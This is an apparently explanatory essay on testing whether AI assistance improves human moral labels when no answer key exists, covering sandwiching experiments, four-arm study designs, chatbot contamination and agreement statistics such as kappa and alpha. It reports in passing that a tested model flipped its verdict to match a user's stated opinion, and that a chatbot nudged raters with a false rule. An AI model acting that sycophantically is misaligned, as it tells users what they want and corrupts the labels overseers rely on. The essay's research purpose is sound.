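# Measuring whether AI assistance improves moral labels when there is no answer key

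## Moral labels, AI assistance and the missing answer key

A moral label is a recorded judgment that an action, or an AI system's answer, is morally acceptable, wrong, or better than another. The people who give these labels are called raters, or annotators in much of the literature. AI developers collect labels in bulk to train and test their systems, and some researchers now show raters an AI-written verdict, some considerations, or a critique of their first answer before they give a final label. It is hard to check whether this assistance improves the labels, because nobody has a set of correct moral verdicts, a *ground truth*, to score them against.

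"Am I the Asshole" is a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers who was in the wrong. One poster writes "pick up" on the tip line instead of tipping when collecting food, reasoning that a pickup customer doesn't take up a table or a server's time. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists the forum's five verdicts in its instructions to models: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out details needed to decide. The verdict a rater picks after reading the tipping post is a moral label.

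Labels feed into training through reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the method, human raters evaluate a model's outputs, and developers train a scoring function on those evaluations and use it to steer the model. If a model had answered the tipping question, a rater's verdict on the answer would be one data point among many. If raters shared a habit, such as siding with whoever tells the story, it would pass into the scoring function.

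Researchers also use labels to test finished models. *SWAY* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to side with the user), drew equal numbers of "at fault" and "not at fault" posts from the forum and gave them to current models. The tipping post comes from a similar test in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). Across three neutral phrasings, the tested model judged the poster not in the wrong in 14 of 15 samples. When the user added the opinion that the poster was in the wrong, the model agreed in 4 of 5 samples. Raters could be using an assistant that is just as easily swayed. Weak labels are also reused in later datasets. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 datasets in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* and found that most trace back to three, whose makers relied mainly on Reddit and crowd workers.

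### Forms of assistance

The most direct form of assistance is a suggested verdict. On the tipping post, the rater would see "not at fault", perhaps with a sentence of explanation, and accept it or change it. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), annotators saw a model's label for the moral theme of a social media post about vaccination, along with the model's explanation, and gave their own judgment. Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) used a less direct version in *MM-SCALE*, where raters scored 21,977 everyday actions, each paired with an image, from 1 (morally unacceptable) to 5. If a model's prediction differed from the rater's score by a point or more, the interface asked the rater to reconfirm. The model could not overwrite the score, but a rater who noticed when the question appeared could work out that the model disagreed.

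An assistant can also list considerations and leave the verdict to the rater. For the tipping post, it could list that somebody packed the order, that wages at some restaurants assume tips, that customs differ from place to place, and that the poster received no table service. Current models seem able to write such lists. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models write the same kind of checklist that philosophers had written for 100 moral dilemmas, and three frontier models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' content. In a further comparison, on 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, eleven models between them produced 5,748 points that the philosophers lacked, against 2,542 the other way round. An automated judge decided what counted as a match in the first comparison, and even a model as small as LLaMA 3.2 3B scored 81.2%, so the matching may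 have been generous. Coverage is probably the lesser worry, because a complete list can still sway the rater by its order or emphasis.

An assistant can also critique a label after the rater drafts it, for example by objecting to a draft of "not at fault". *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested this kind of objection on two trolley problems. In the first, one can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one person, and in the second, by pushing one person off a footbridge into its path. After reading a model's counterargument, 32.31% of participants reversed their judgment in the first dilemma and 36.92% in the second. The experiment had no group that read counterarguments by humans, so it cannot show that the effect is specific to AI. The reversal rates also do not show whether participants changed their judgments for good reasons.

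The effect of the form of assistance is easiest to see in a field with an answer key, such as fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, showed raters different parts of a fact-checking assistant's output for sentences where the assistant's confidence was low. When the assistant's verdict was right, raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted raters (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when it was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, evidence alone no longer helped, and the full display with its confidence score lowered accuracy.

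Considerations play roughly the same role in moral labelling as evidence does in fact-checking, which is some reason for an AI to give raters considerations rather than verdicts. The parallel is loose, because a rater can check a quotation against its web page, whereas how much weight a consideration deserves is part of what people disagree about.

### Why there is no answer key

Each of those percentages depends on reference labels. Jain and colleagues could detect over-reliance because they knew which of the assistant's verdicts were wrong and could check what raters did on those sentences. The tipping post has no reference label, so nobody can tell which of its raters the assistant corrected and which it misled.

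Philosophers give a fundamental reason for this. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) point out that scoring a system's moral answers presupposes moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. It also presupposes that people have access to these moral facts. Both assumptions are contested. Using average opinion instead doesn't solve the problem. Their example is the Moral Machine, an online game that gathered people's views on whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Its data describe what some people say on average, which is a sociological fact and only a proxy for what is right. They conclude that benchmarking ethics is impossible, partly because no dataset can also cover the range of situations a system will meet.

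The practical problem remains even if moral realism is true and there is a fact about the untipped pick-up order. Somebody still has to write that fact into the answer key, and what they write is another rater's moral label. People also write the reference labels in fact-checking, but they can point to a source that settles most disputes. Anti-realists are in the same position as realists, since they too will want to know whether raters misread the post, overlooked the staff, or repeated what the assistant told them. Measurement can therefore start before the metaethical question is settled.

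Some moral verdicts, such as that torturing someone for fun is wrong, are secure enough to serve as an answer key. Checking labels against them will catch careless raters. But raters get these cases right without assistance, so success on them cannot show that assistance improves the labels that are in doubt.

### Three meanings of "better"

A "better" label can mean one that is closer to a moral truth. This is the most ambitious meaning, and no study can directly observe whether a label is better in this sense.

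Improvement can also mean that the label is closer to the rater's own considered judgment, which is what this person would say with the relevant information, calm and time, under conditions that favour good judgment. This matters if first reactions are unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that they often are, because people form value judgments on the spot from whatever the question makes salient. A quick label on the tipping post may then depend a good deal on the post's wording. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks whether the "true" values behind such effects correspond to anything real, and warns that correcting for the effects could remove valuable information or give someone a way to remove inconvenient feedback. AI assistance is a correction of this sort, and whoever designs it influences which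 considerations the rater sees.

"Better" can also mean a more faithful record of a population's views. Clausen and colleagues separate normative ethics, which asks what makes an act right, from descriptive ethics, which studies how people in fact judge. They object to datasets that score models against lay opinion and call the result "accuracy" rather than "agreement". Park and colleagues state that their ratings reflect English-speaking annotators in the US and UK, and do not claim that the ratings are universally correct. The record also depends on how the question is asked. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that respondents cannot select a viewpoint that is missing from the options. A form that offers only "at fault" and "not at fault" will therefore miss everyone who thinks neither side did wrong. Even a perfect record of people's views would not settle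 what is right. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence for alignment but not as its final standard, since a discriminatory policy can be popular.

The same change of label can be an improvement under one of these meanings and not under another. In an invented example, 20 of 100 unassisted raters find the tipping poster at fault. The raters then read a list of considerations that mentions the staff's wages, and 25 more switch to "at fault", making 45. In a good survey of the target population, 22% find the poster at fault. A week later, the researchers give the 25 switchers full information and plenty of time, and 22 keep the new verdict while 3 return to the old one.

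| Meaning of "better" | Standard of comparison | Effect of the 25 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to moral truth | Unknown | All 25 better if the poster did wrong, all 25 worse if not |
| Closer to the rater's considered judgment | Each switcher's verdict a week later | 22 better, 3 worse |
| More faithful record of the population | Survey figure of 22% | Worse: the gap grows from 2 to 23 percentage points |

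The assisted labels are worse for a system that has to predict how the public will react to people who do not tip, but better for one meant to reflect what people would stand by after thinking, provided the later verdicts can be trusted. Researchers who choose between these standards only after seeing the data can report success either way. The two standards would be closer if the survey also gave respondents information and time to think, but that would be a different and more expensive survey.

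### Reliability and validity

Whichever meaning a study adopts, labelling is an attempt to measure something. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, develop this view from a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers. They divide measurement into four stages: defining the concept, building an instrument for it, applying the instrument to particular items, and questioning the results. Problems with labelling the tipping post can start at the first stage, because "in the wrong" might mean that the poster broke a duty, was rude, or deserves blame. Unless the instructions specify which, two raters can give different labels without disagreeing about ethics.

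A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it measures what it is meant to measure. It can be reliable without being valid. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) provides a nearly pure example, in which language models at an early stage of training gave nearly the same verdict on every forum post. A second run would produce very similar labels, even though the labels contain no judgment of the posts.

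Harvey and colleagues find that annotation teams rely heavily on agreement between raters, which bears on reliability, and often treat it as a sign of validity. Raters can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way, or because they were all influenced by the same AI-written text. Teams check far less often whether the same rater gives an item the same label twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of over 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported this check.

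Validity is harder to assess, but assessing it does not always require an answer key. Researchers can check whether the labels cover the whole concept (content validity), whether they correlate with other sound measurements of related things (convergent validity), and whether they track something they should not (discriminant validity). On discriminant validity, Harvey and colleagues mention language benchmarks in which researchers could predict from an example which annotator had written it. For assisted moral labels, the equivalent warning sign would be that researchers can predict the label from the assistant's text without reading the post.

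When labels go wrong, the remedy depends on why. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems, which the tipping post can illustrate.

| Source | Definition | On the tipping post |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | The rater judges tipping as an institution, not this poster |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not determine the label | "In the wrong" could mean rude or blameworthy |
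| Impossibility | The item lacks the information needed | The post does not mention whether staff depend on tips from pick-up orders |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on personal values, beliefs or assumptions | Raters differ on whether a custom can create a duty |
| Identity | The label comes from the wrong kind of annotator | The rater pastes in the assistant's verdict where the study wanted a human view |

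Assistance will affect these five differently. A reminder of the instructions may well reduce error. It cannot fix impossibility, because the post lacks the necessary facts, and an assistant that fills the gap with a plausible guess replaces an honest "not enough information" with a confident verdict. With subjectivity, what counts as better depends on the study's purpose. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions and a finer set of labels, which makes sense if the differences between raters are a nuisance. If the study set out to record what a population thinks, those differences are its findings, and an assistant that removes them damages the data. The identity problem is the easiest to overlook, since a copied label is still recorded under a human rater's name.

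### Rawls on considered judgments

Appealing to considered judgment requires explaining what makes a judgment considered, without defining it as one that reaches the right verdict. The American philosopher John Rawls attempted this in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He held that the objectivity of moral knowledge depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules and the decisions people base on them, not on whether values exist as entities.

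Rawls first defined a competent moral judge. Such a judge has normal intelligence, knows how the world works and the facts of the case, and is reasonable, meaning willing to look for reasons on both sides, to reconsider, and to allow for his own biases. He also has a sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, from experience or imagination, and gives each the care he would give his own. The definition doesn't require special moral expertise (whether experts judge more reliably is an empirical matter) or refer to the judge's verdicts. Rawls wanted to support moral principles by showing that competent judges' decisions fit them, so the argument would be circular if judges had to accept the principles to count as competent. Researchers choosing raters for a test of AI assistance should follow the same rule, because keeping only raters whose labels look sensible to them would make their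 own moral views a hidden answer key.

He then set seven conditions on the judgments themselves:

- The judge faces no consequences for deciding one way or the other.
- The judge does not stand to gain personally.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one and not especially difficult.
- Careful inquiry into the facts has come first, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
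- The judge feels certain of the judgment.
- The judgment is stable: competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
- The judge has not reached it by consciously applying ethical principles.

Rawls hoped to find principles that would reproduce such considered judgments case by case. He set four tests for those principles: they fit the considered judgments, competent judges come to accept them after open discussion, they settle cases that now divide opinion, and judges who see a conflict between the principles and their own judgment sometimes decide that the judgment was mistaken. Rawls thought considered judgments were the most likely place to find people's sense of right and wrong, but still open to correction, so they are not an answer key.

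A rater of the tipping post easily meets several of the conditions, since the case is ordinary and the rater has nothing to gain. The fourth condition fails because the restaurant's staff never state their side. A list of considerations could partly repair this, although a model would be writing the staff's case for them. A suggested verdict would not help the rater meet any of Rawls's conditions, except perhaps the one about feeling certain. The ban on consciously applying principles matters less here, because Rawls needed it to test principles against the judgments, and labelling studies are usually not designed to do that.

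The stability condition is the troublesome one because it would exclude contested posts, where raters might most need help. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third the other, and a third cannot decide, Rawls counts none of their judgments as considered. It seems wiser to apply his conditions on information and impartiality to each rater separately, and to measure agreement rather than require it. Agreement also calls for caution when raters share an assistant. Rawls trusted the shared element in many people's judgments because individual leanings tend to cancel out across many judges and many cases, but an assistant's leanings do not cancel out if all the judges have read the same assistant's output.

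## Comparing unassisted raters, assisted raters, the AI alone and experts

The obvious way to test whether assistance improves labels is to compare assisted raters' labels with those of unassisted raters. It is just as important to compare them with the AI's own verdicts and with the labels of people who have some claim to judge better than ordinary raters. This four-way comparison grew out of research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

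### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) starts with the example of health advice. GPT-3, then a leading language model, had absorbed far more about illness than most people on Reddit, but its answers read like those of a random internet user. Cotra proposed "sandwiching" such a model between people less capable than it at the task and people more capable, and looking for ways to help the first group reproduce the second group's judgments. In the discussion under the post, she agreed with a commenter that the experts must take no part in training and only check the result at the end. A method that needs experts during training can't be used for tasks on which no expert is good enough.

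Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were the first to test the proposal, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions with known answers. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions, from school to professional level. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, and raters had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each rater answered 100 questions while chatting freely with an AI assistant, then a different 100 without it. The study used published estimates in place of an expert group.

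| Share of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted raters | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone (best prompting method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Assisted raters | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assisted raters beat both the model and their own unassisted scores by wide margins. The model is long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the design is still standard. The figures come from only four raters per task. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each but dropped one because that person outscored the model without help (with 84% on MMLU, for instance). The design requires unassisted raters to score below the model, but dropping those who don't removes the raters whom assistance is least likely to help. Raters also learned the correct answer after every question, which isn't possible in a study of moral labels.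 They reported that the model was more useful on factual questions than on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things, and moral labelling involves a lot of interpretation.

Some recent versions of this comparison use hardly any human participants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether non-experts could specify a website as well as professionals. In the main experiment, one language model simulated the user and another judged the result, with smaller checks on real people. This is an inexpensive way to develop a method, but it would be a poor way to test assistance for moral labels, because the open question there is how human raters react to what the AI writes.

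### Deferring to the assistant

Bowman and colleagues thought their raters had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that on MMLU, raters who ended up with the right answer had held shorter conversations than those who got it wrong (4.5 turns against 5.6). The difference was larger in a replication (3.6 against 5.8). The raters may instead have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

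A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could explain the assisted raters' accuracy on MMLU. The questions have four options, so raters who score 57.2% alone might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. Suppose they keep the answers they know and copy the model's on the other questions. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly. If it were equally accurate on the questions the raters did not know, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, almost exactly what the assisted raters scored. That assumption is generous, because the model is probably less accurate on questions that people find hard. Long conversations may also just be a sign of hard questions. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between conversation length and accuracy. The explanation may therefore fit MMLU but not QuALITY.

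Raters can follow this strategy without evaluating the AI's reasoning, and it helps less as models come to know everything the rater knows. Recchia and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which it would not work. In their Study 1, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions that were hard for non-specialists, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, an OpenAI system from 2023, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They gave a probability for each answer, discussed the question with the model, and gave a probability again. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

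Participants were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers. Overall, participants who read arguments for both sides scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. On the questions the model got wrong, though, those who had read both sides were clearly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis, so it needs repeating, but it is consistent with their finding that participants who had read both sides moved less towards the model's answer.

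The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong but the participant's final answer was right. In 20 of them, the model switched to the correct answer and argued for it. In 40, the participant caught the model in contradictions, worked out the answer by questioning it, or both. So some people can evaluate an AI's claims, though catching contradictions will get harder with models that contradict themselves less.

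In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers read an AI answer, again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received AI-written suggestions on what to look up. Those who received suggestions scored 73%, and those who didn't scored 74%. The suggestions may have been too poor to help, since experts judged only about 40% of them useful. More worryingly, research made people in both groups more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, with people who had seen the answer counting whatever supported it and overlooking the rest. A separate group of ten did the same research without seeing an AI answer. They also scored 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 people in the main study.

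For moral labels, Study 1 offers some support for showing raters considerations on both sides. Study 2 suggests that raters can't be relied on to correct a verdict once they have seen it, even when they can check it on the internet. A rater judging the tipping post has much less to check a verdict against.

### Evidence from other human-AI teams

These disappointing results are fairly typical. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of this meta-analysis, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Teams also showed losses on decision tasks and gains on creating content, and moral labelling is a decision task. Results may be improving, since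 the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall loss or gain.

A newer fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues suggests a way around this problem. The AI alone judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, and the majority vote of unassisted raters judged 80.6% correctly. The researchers then ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and accepted its most common verdict if it appeared in more than 62% of the runs. Otherwise, they sent the sentence to people. This happened for 280 of the 1,918 sentences, and people were more accurate on these than the AI, which was right 60.5% of the time. Dividing the sentences this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's search results and quotations.

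The same division of labour would direct people's time to the moral cases where the AI's verdicts vary, but without an answer key we can't check that those are the cases it gets wrong. Jain and colleagues had an answer key, which they used to show that low confidence went with mistakes and to choose the threshold. If a model gives the same verdict on the tipping post 50 times out of 50, its verdict is consistent but could still be wrong.

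### The four-arm design

A study of moral labels can use the sandwich design and make the AI alone a separate arm (a group or condition in an experiment). In the simplest version, every arm labels the same posts.

| Arm | What it does | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted raters | Read the post and give a label | The baseline |
| Assisted raters | Read the post and the AI's material, then give a label | The effect of assistance, by comparison with the baseline |
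| AI alone | Gives its own verdict on the post | The score a rater could get by copying |
| Experts | Read the post without AI and give a label | A target to measure progress against |

Researchers need to score all four arms against the same standard. Without an answer key, they usually use the verdicts of a separate reference panel, and an arm's score is the share of its labels that match the panel's. The panel must not include members of the expert arm, because their labels would then be scored partly against their own verdicts.

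Researchers should randomly assign raters to work with or without assistance. If raters choose, the assisted group may include more people who like AI or who find the task hard, and the comparison will partly measure those differences. Dropouts can also bias a randomised comparison. Reading a list of considerations takes time, and if impatient raters drop out of the assisted group, the more careful ones who remain will make assistance look better than it is. Researchers should therefore report dropouts separately for each group.

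The baseline also depends on what unassisted raters are allowed to use. In Study 1 by Recchia and colleagues, people without AI scored 55% using only their own knowledge. The ten people in Study 2 who could search the web scored 73% on questions from the same fields. The gap is only suggestive because the people and questions were different, but much of the apparent benefit of AI may come from extra information or time. Unassisted raters should therefore get as much time with the tipping post as assisted raters. If the assistant's list includes facts about restaurant wages, another group could read the same facts on a plain page.

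The choice of posts matters because, on most posts, a rater who copies the AI and a rater who judges well will give similar labels. If the AI and the panel agree on 72 of 100 posts, the difference between these raters will show on the other 28. Two assisted groups could each match the panel on 70 posts, the first on 66 of the 72 and 4 of the 28, and the second on 56 of the 72 and 14 of the 28. The first group is mostly following the AI. Researchers can include more posts on which the AI and the panel differ, as long as they weight the results back to the normal mix before reporting an overall score.

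A subtler mistake is to select the posts on which unassisted raters did badly and then reuse those raters' labels as the baseline. Some of the low scores will be due to chance, so a new group of raters would do better on the same posts even without help. Choosing the posts with a separate pilot group avoids this.

### Separate groups or the same rater twice

Researchers can compare assisted raters with a separate unassisted group, or have each rater label a post, read the AI's material and label it again. The second design needs fewer raters and shows who changed their labels. But people also change their labels because they looked again, or because being asked again suggests that their first answer was wrong. A control group that labels twice without assistance can separate these effects from the effect of assistance. Suppose agreement with the panel rises from 0.62 to 0.70 with assistance,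 and from 0.62 to 0.65 in the control group. The effect of assistance is then (0.70 − 0.62) − (0.65 − 0.62) = 0.05, and the other 0.03 came from labeling twice.

Asking for a first label can also change how people use the assistance. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less blindly on AI advice when they had to commit to a decision before seeing it. A before-and-after study may therefore make an assistant look safer than it will be in ordinary work, where raters see the AI's text from the start. It seems best to take the main result from separate groups who work as raters normally would, and to have some of the assisted raters draft a label first so that researchers can see which labels change.

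### The AI-alone arm

Recchia and colleagues' participants improved by 16 percentage points, which would have looked like a success without an AI-alone arm. The model alone scored 75%, which showed that the discussion had added nothing beyond what participants could have gained by copying the model's answers. The arm is needed even when the assistant gives considerations but no verdict, because raters can often guess which verdict the considerations support. In that case, researchers ask the same model for its verdict separately.

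For a fair comparison, the AI-alone arm needs a strong prompt. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the model's score on MMLU ranged from 57.2% to 65.6% depending on the prompt, and the assisted raters' lead over the model looks almost twice as large when measured against the lower score. Researchers should also sample the AI's answer to each post several times and use the average score, because its verdict can differ from one run to the next, as shown by the 20 conversations in which Recchia and colleagues' model switched to the correct answer.

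If the AI alone matches the panel better than assisted raters do, whether it should replace them depends on what the labels are for. Its verdicts are the wrong kind of data for recording what people think, however closely they match the panel, and they can't serve as an independent check on the AI itself.

### Chatbots in the unassisted arm

Raters who work online can open a chatbot in another window, so the unassisted arm may include people who had AI help. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, a study of 133 paid participants by Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), some people tried to use an outside language model for the parts that required writing. The researchers disqualified people who submitted such text or who produced answers faster than anyone could type them, but they do not report how many. Checks like these work on written answers, but they cannot show whether a rater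 who chose a moral label with a single click copied it from a chatbot.

If a fraction c of the unassisted raters copy a chatbot that scores M, and the rest score U, the arm's observed score is (1 − c)U + cM. For example, if U = 0.62, M = 0.72 and c = 0.3, the observed baseline is 0.65, so assisted raters who score 0.70 appear to gain 0.05 when the real gain is 0.08. This contamination makes the gain from assistance look too small if the chatbot scores higher than the raters who work alone, and too large if it scores lower.

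Telling raters not to use AI is necessary but probably not enough. In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues also required screen recordings, which are more convincing, but a rater can still use a phone. Labelling in a supervised room is safer but costs more. Researchers can also ask raters afterwards whether they used AI, promise that the answer won't affect their pay, and treat the share who admit it as a lower bound for c. Experts and panel members can use chatbots too. A contaminated panel is worse than a contaminated baseline, because copying the AI then counts as agreeing with the standard.

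### Share of the gap closed

Sandwiching experiments invite a simple summary, the share of the gap between unassisted raters and experts that assistance closes:

share of gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 results, assistance closed 55% of the gap between unassisted raters and experts on MMLU, or (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2), and 63% on QuALITY. Replacing the assisted score with the AI's own score shows that copying its answers would have closed 26% and 41%. By this measure, the raters added something to the AI's answers, though perhaps only what they already knew.

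Suppose a study scores moral labels by the share of posts on which they match a separate panel's labels. Unassisted raters score 0.62, assisted raters 0.70, the AI alone 0.72 and experts 0.78. Assistance closes (0.70 − 0.62) / (0.78 − 0.62) = 0.5, or half, of the gap between unassisted raters and experts. But the AI alone closes (0.72 − 0.62) / 0.16, or about 63%, so a rater who copied every verdict without reading the posts would score higher than the average assisted rater. The study should therefore report the difference between assisted raters and the AI, here −0.02, alongside the share of the gap closed. A negative difference doesn't prove that the raters copied, because they may have judged for themselves and disagreed with the panel more often than the AI did. Only a separate test, such as reversing the side the assistant argues for, can distinguish these explanations.

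The share is also much less precise than it looks, because its numerator and denominator are both uncertain. With 400 independent labels in each of the three human arms, the 95% interval around the 50% share runs from roughly 16% to 84%. Real studies with the same number of labels are less precise still, because each rater gives several labels and each post receives several.

### When the experts are in dispute

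Bowman and colleagues could assume that experts do better on exam questions, but whether experts make better moral judgments is disputed. A commenter on Cotra's post pointed out early on that people hardly disagree about the standards for judging medical advice, so sandwiching on medical advice leaves out much of what makes ethics hard. Moral philosophers know more arguments than most raters of the tipping post, but they may not be better at telling who was in the wrong.

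If the expert arm and the panel both consist of philosophers, the gap may partly measure how alike philosophers think, and closing it means that raters' answers have become more like philosophers' answers. With a panel of ordinary citizens, the experts may score barely higher than the unassisted raters, or even lower, and the formula then gives misleading results. If unassisted raters score 0.62, assisted raters 0.66 and experts 0.64, assistance has closed 200% of the gap. If the experts score 0.60 instead, the result is −200%, although assisted raters still agree with the panel more than unassisted raters do. When the gap is small or negative, researchers should report the four scores instead of the ratio.

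Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, discussing their fact-checking work online, called humans "definitionally accurate" about human values, which might suggest that raters need no experts. A critic objected that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. Bridgers agreed that people can misjudge what their values imply, for instance under time pressure. She said the claim was only that nothing counts as a human value unless humans would endorse it under the best conditions, and she suggested expert judgment, deliberation and AI assistance as ways to get closer to those conditions. The critic replied that people's conclusions also depend on what they happen to have read and how someone framed the arguments, so there is no single answer to be accurate about.

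Both sides have a point, and a study can accommodate both by changing what makes the upper group "expert". Another commenter on Cotra's post suggested creating the less capable group artificially, by giving capable people too little time or withholding some of the facts. The QuALITY task was similar, in that the untimed readers differed from the raters mainly in having time to read the story. For the tipping post, the upper group could be ordinary raters who get half an hour, the restaurant's side of the story and the local customs on tipping. It is much easier to defend the claim that these raters have more time and information than the claim that they have moral expertise. This design also fits the idea of considered judgment. The critic's worry remains, because somebody has to choose what the upper group reads, and a different selection might produce different verdicts.

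### Testing the assistance where answers are known

Researchers can also test the assistance on a similar task that has an answer key before using it on moral labels. The study by Khadar and colleagues helps show how well this works, because the same people used the same chatbot on one task with known answers and one without. The chatbot was Socratic, meaning that it questioned people about their reasons and was not supposed to offer its own view. Each participant labelled one product review as sarcastic or not, and decided whether one sentence expressed a particular relation, such as that a person had lived in a place. They then discussed both labels with the chatbot and labelled again.

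On the 21 relation items with known answers, accuracy rose from 53.5% (38 of 71 labels) to 64.8% (46 of 71) after raters discussed the items with the chatbot. In an earlier study in which people discussed the same items with one another, it rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%. The comparison favors the chatbot, but the number of labels is small, and no control group took a second look without the chatbot.

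The whole gain came from one label, which is more troubling. Correct "not expressed" labels rose from 20 to 29, while correct "expressed" labels fell from 18 to 17. Khadar and colleagues also report that the chatbot sometimes wrongly claimed that a sentence must state the relation explicitly. Raters' most common mistake was seeing a relation that was not there, so a chatbot that just pushed them towards "not expressed" would have raised the score. An assistant that leans towards "not at fault" could pass a test in the same way if raters were too harsh on the test items, and then mislead them about the tipping post. A test set should therefore include items that raters get wrong in each direction, and researchers should check the gain for each label separately.

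The results also differed between the two tasks. People changed 24% of their relation labels but only 6% of their sarcasm labels. The chatbot may have helped less with sarcasm, or there may have been less to correct, and without an answer key nobody can tell which. Confidence ratings don't help distinguish these explanations, because confidence rose on both tasks. Across the two, the share of labels that people felt very sure of rose from 58% to 85%.

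A task closer to moral labelling would be a better test. Raters could read forum posts and apply a written code of conduct instead of their own moral views, using items on which the code settles the answer. This keeps the storytelling, the one-sided narrator and the assistant's writing style, and removes only the judgment about what matters. Researchers can then check whether assisted raters do worse than unassisted ones on the items the assistant gets wrong. If they do, the assistance is not ready for cases where nobody can spot the mistakes. Otherwise, it has passed a test of reading and rule-following, but could still sway raters on how much the staff's wages should count. A long labelling project would also have to repeat the test as it goes along, because the result may not last. In the fact-checking study, the benefit faded with practice.

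## Agreement between raters and how shared assistance inflates it

Researchers who have no answer key usually measure agreement between raters instead, which is easy because it takes only two labels on the same post and no experts or panel. But showing every rater the same AI-written text tends to make their labels more alike whether or not the labels get better, an effect called homogenization.

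### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can be high just because one label is much more common than the others. Artstein describes a project in which annotators looked for passages about gene renaming in a text of more than 19,000 words. Those passages made up about 200 words. Two annotators who picked completely different sets of 200 words would still have agreed on 98% of the text.

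Cohen's kappa, the most popular measure for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement the raters would reach if they used each label as often as they do now but assigned labels without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For Artstein's two imaginary annotators, kappa is about −0.01.

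Suppose Ana and Ben each label 100 forum posts.

| | Ben: at fault | Ben: not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: at fault | 20 | 10 |
| Ana: not at fault | 20 | 50 |

They agree on 70 posts, so Po = 0.70. Ana says "at fault" 30% of the time and Ben 40%, so Pe = 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.35.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

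α = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. To find De, researchers pool all the labels and work out how often two drawn at random would differ. Ana and Ben gave 70 "at fault" labels and 130 "not at fault" labels, so De = 2 × 70 × 130 / (200 × 199) = 0.457, and alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.457 = 0.34. Here the two measures are nearly equal. Alpha is more useful when there are more than two raters, when some raters skip posts, or when the labels form a scale on which 1 and 5 are further apart than 1 and 2.

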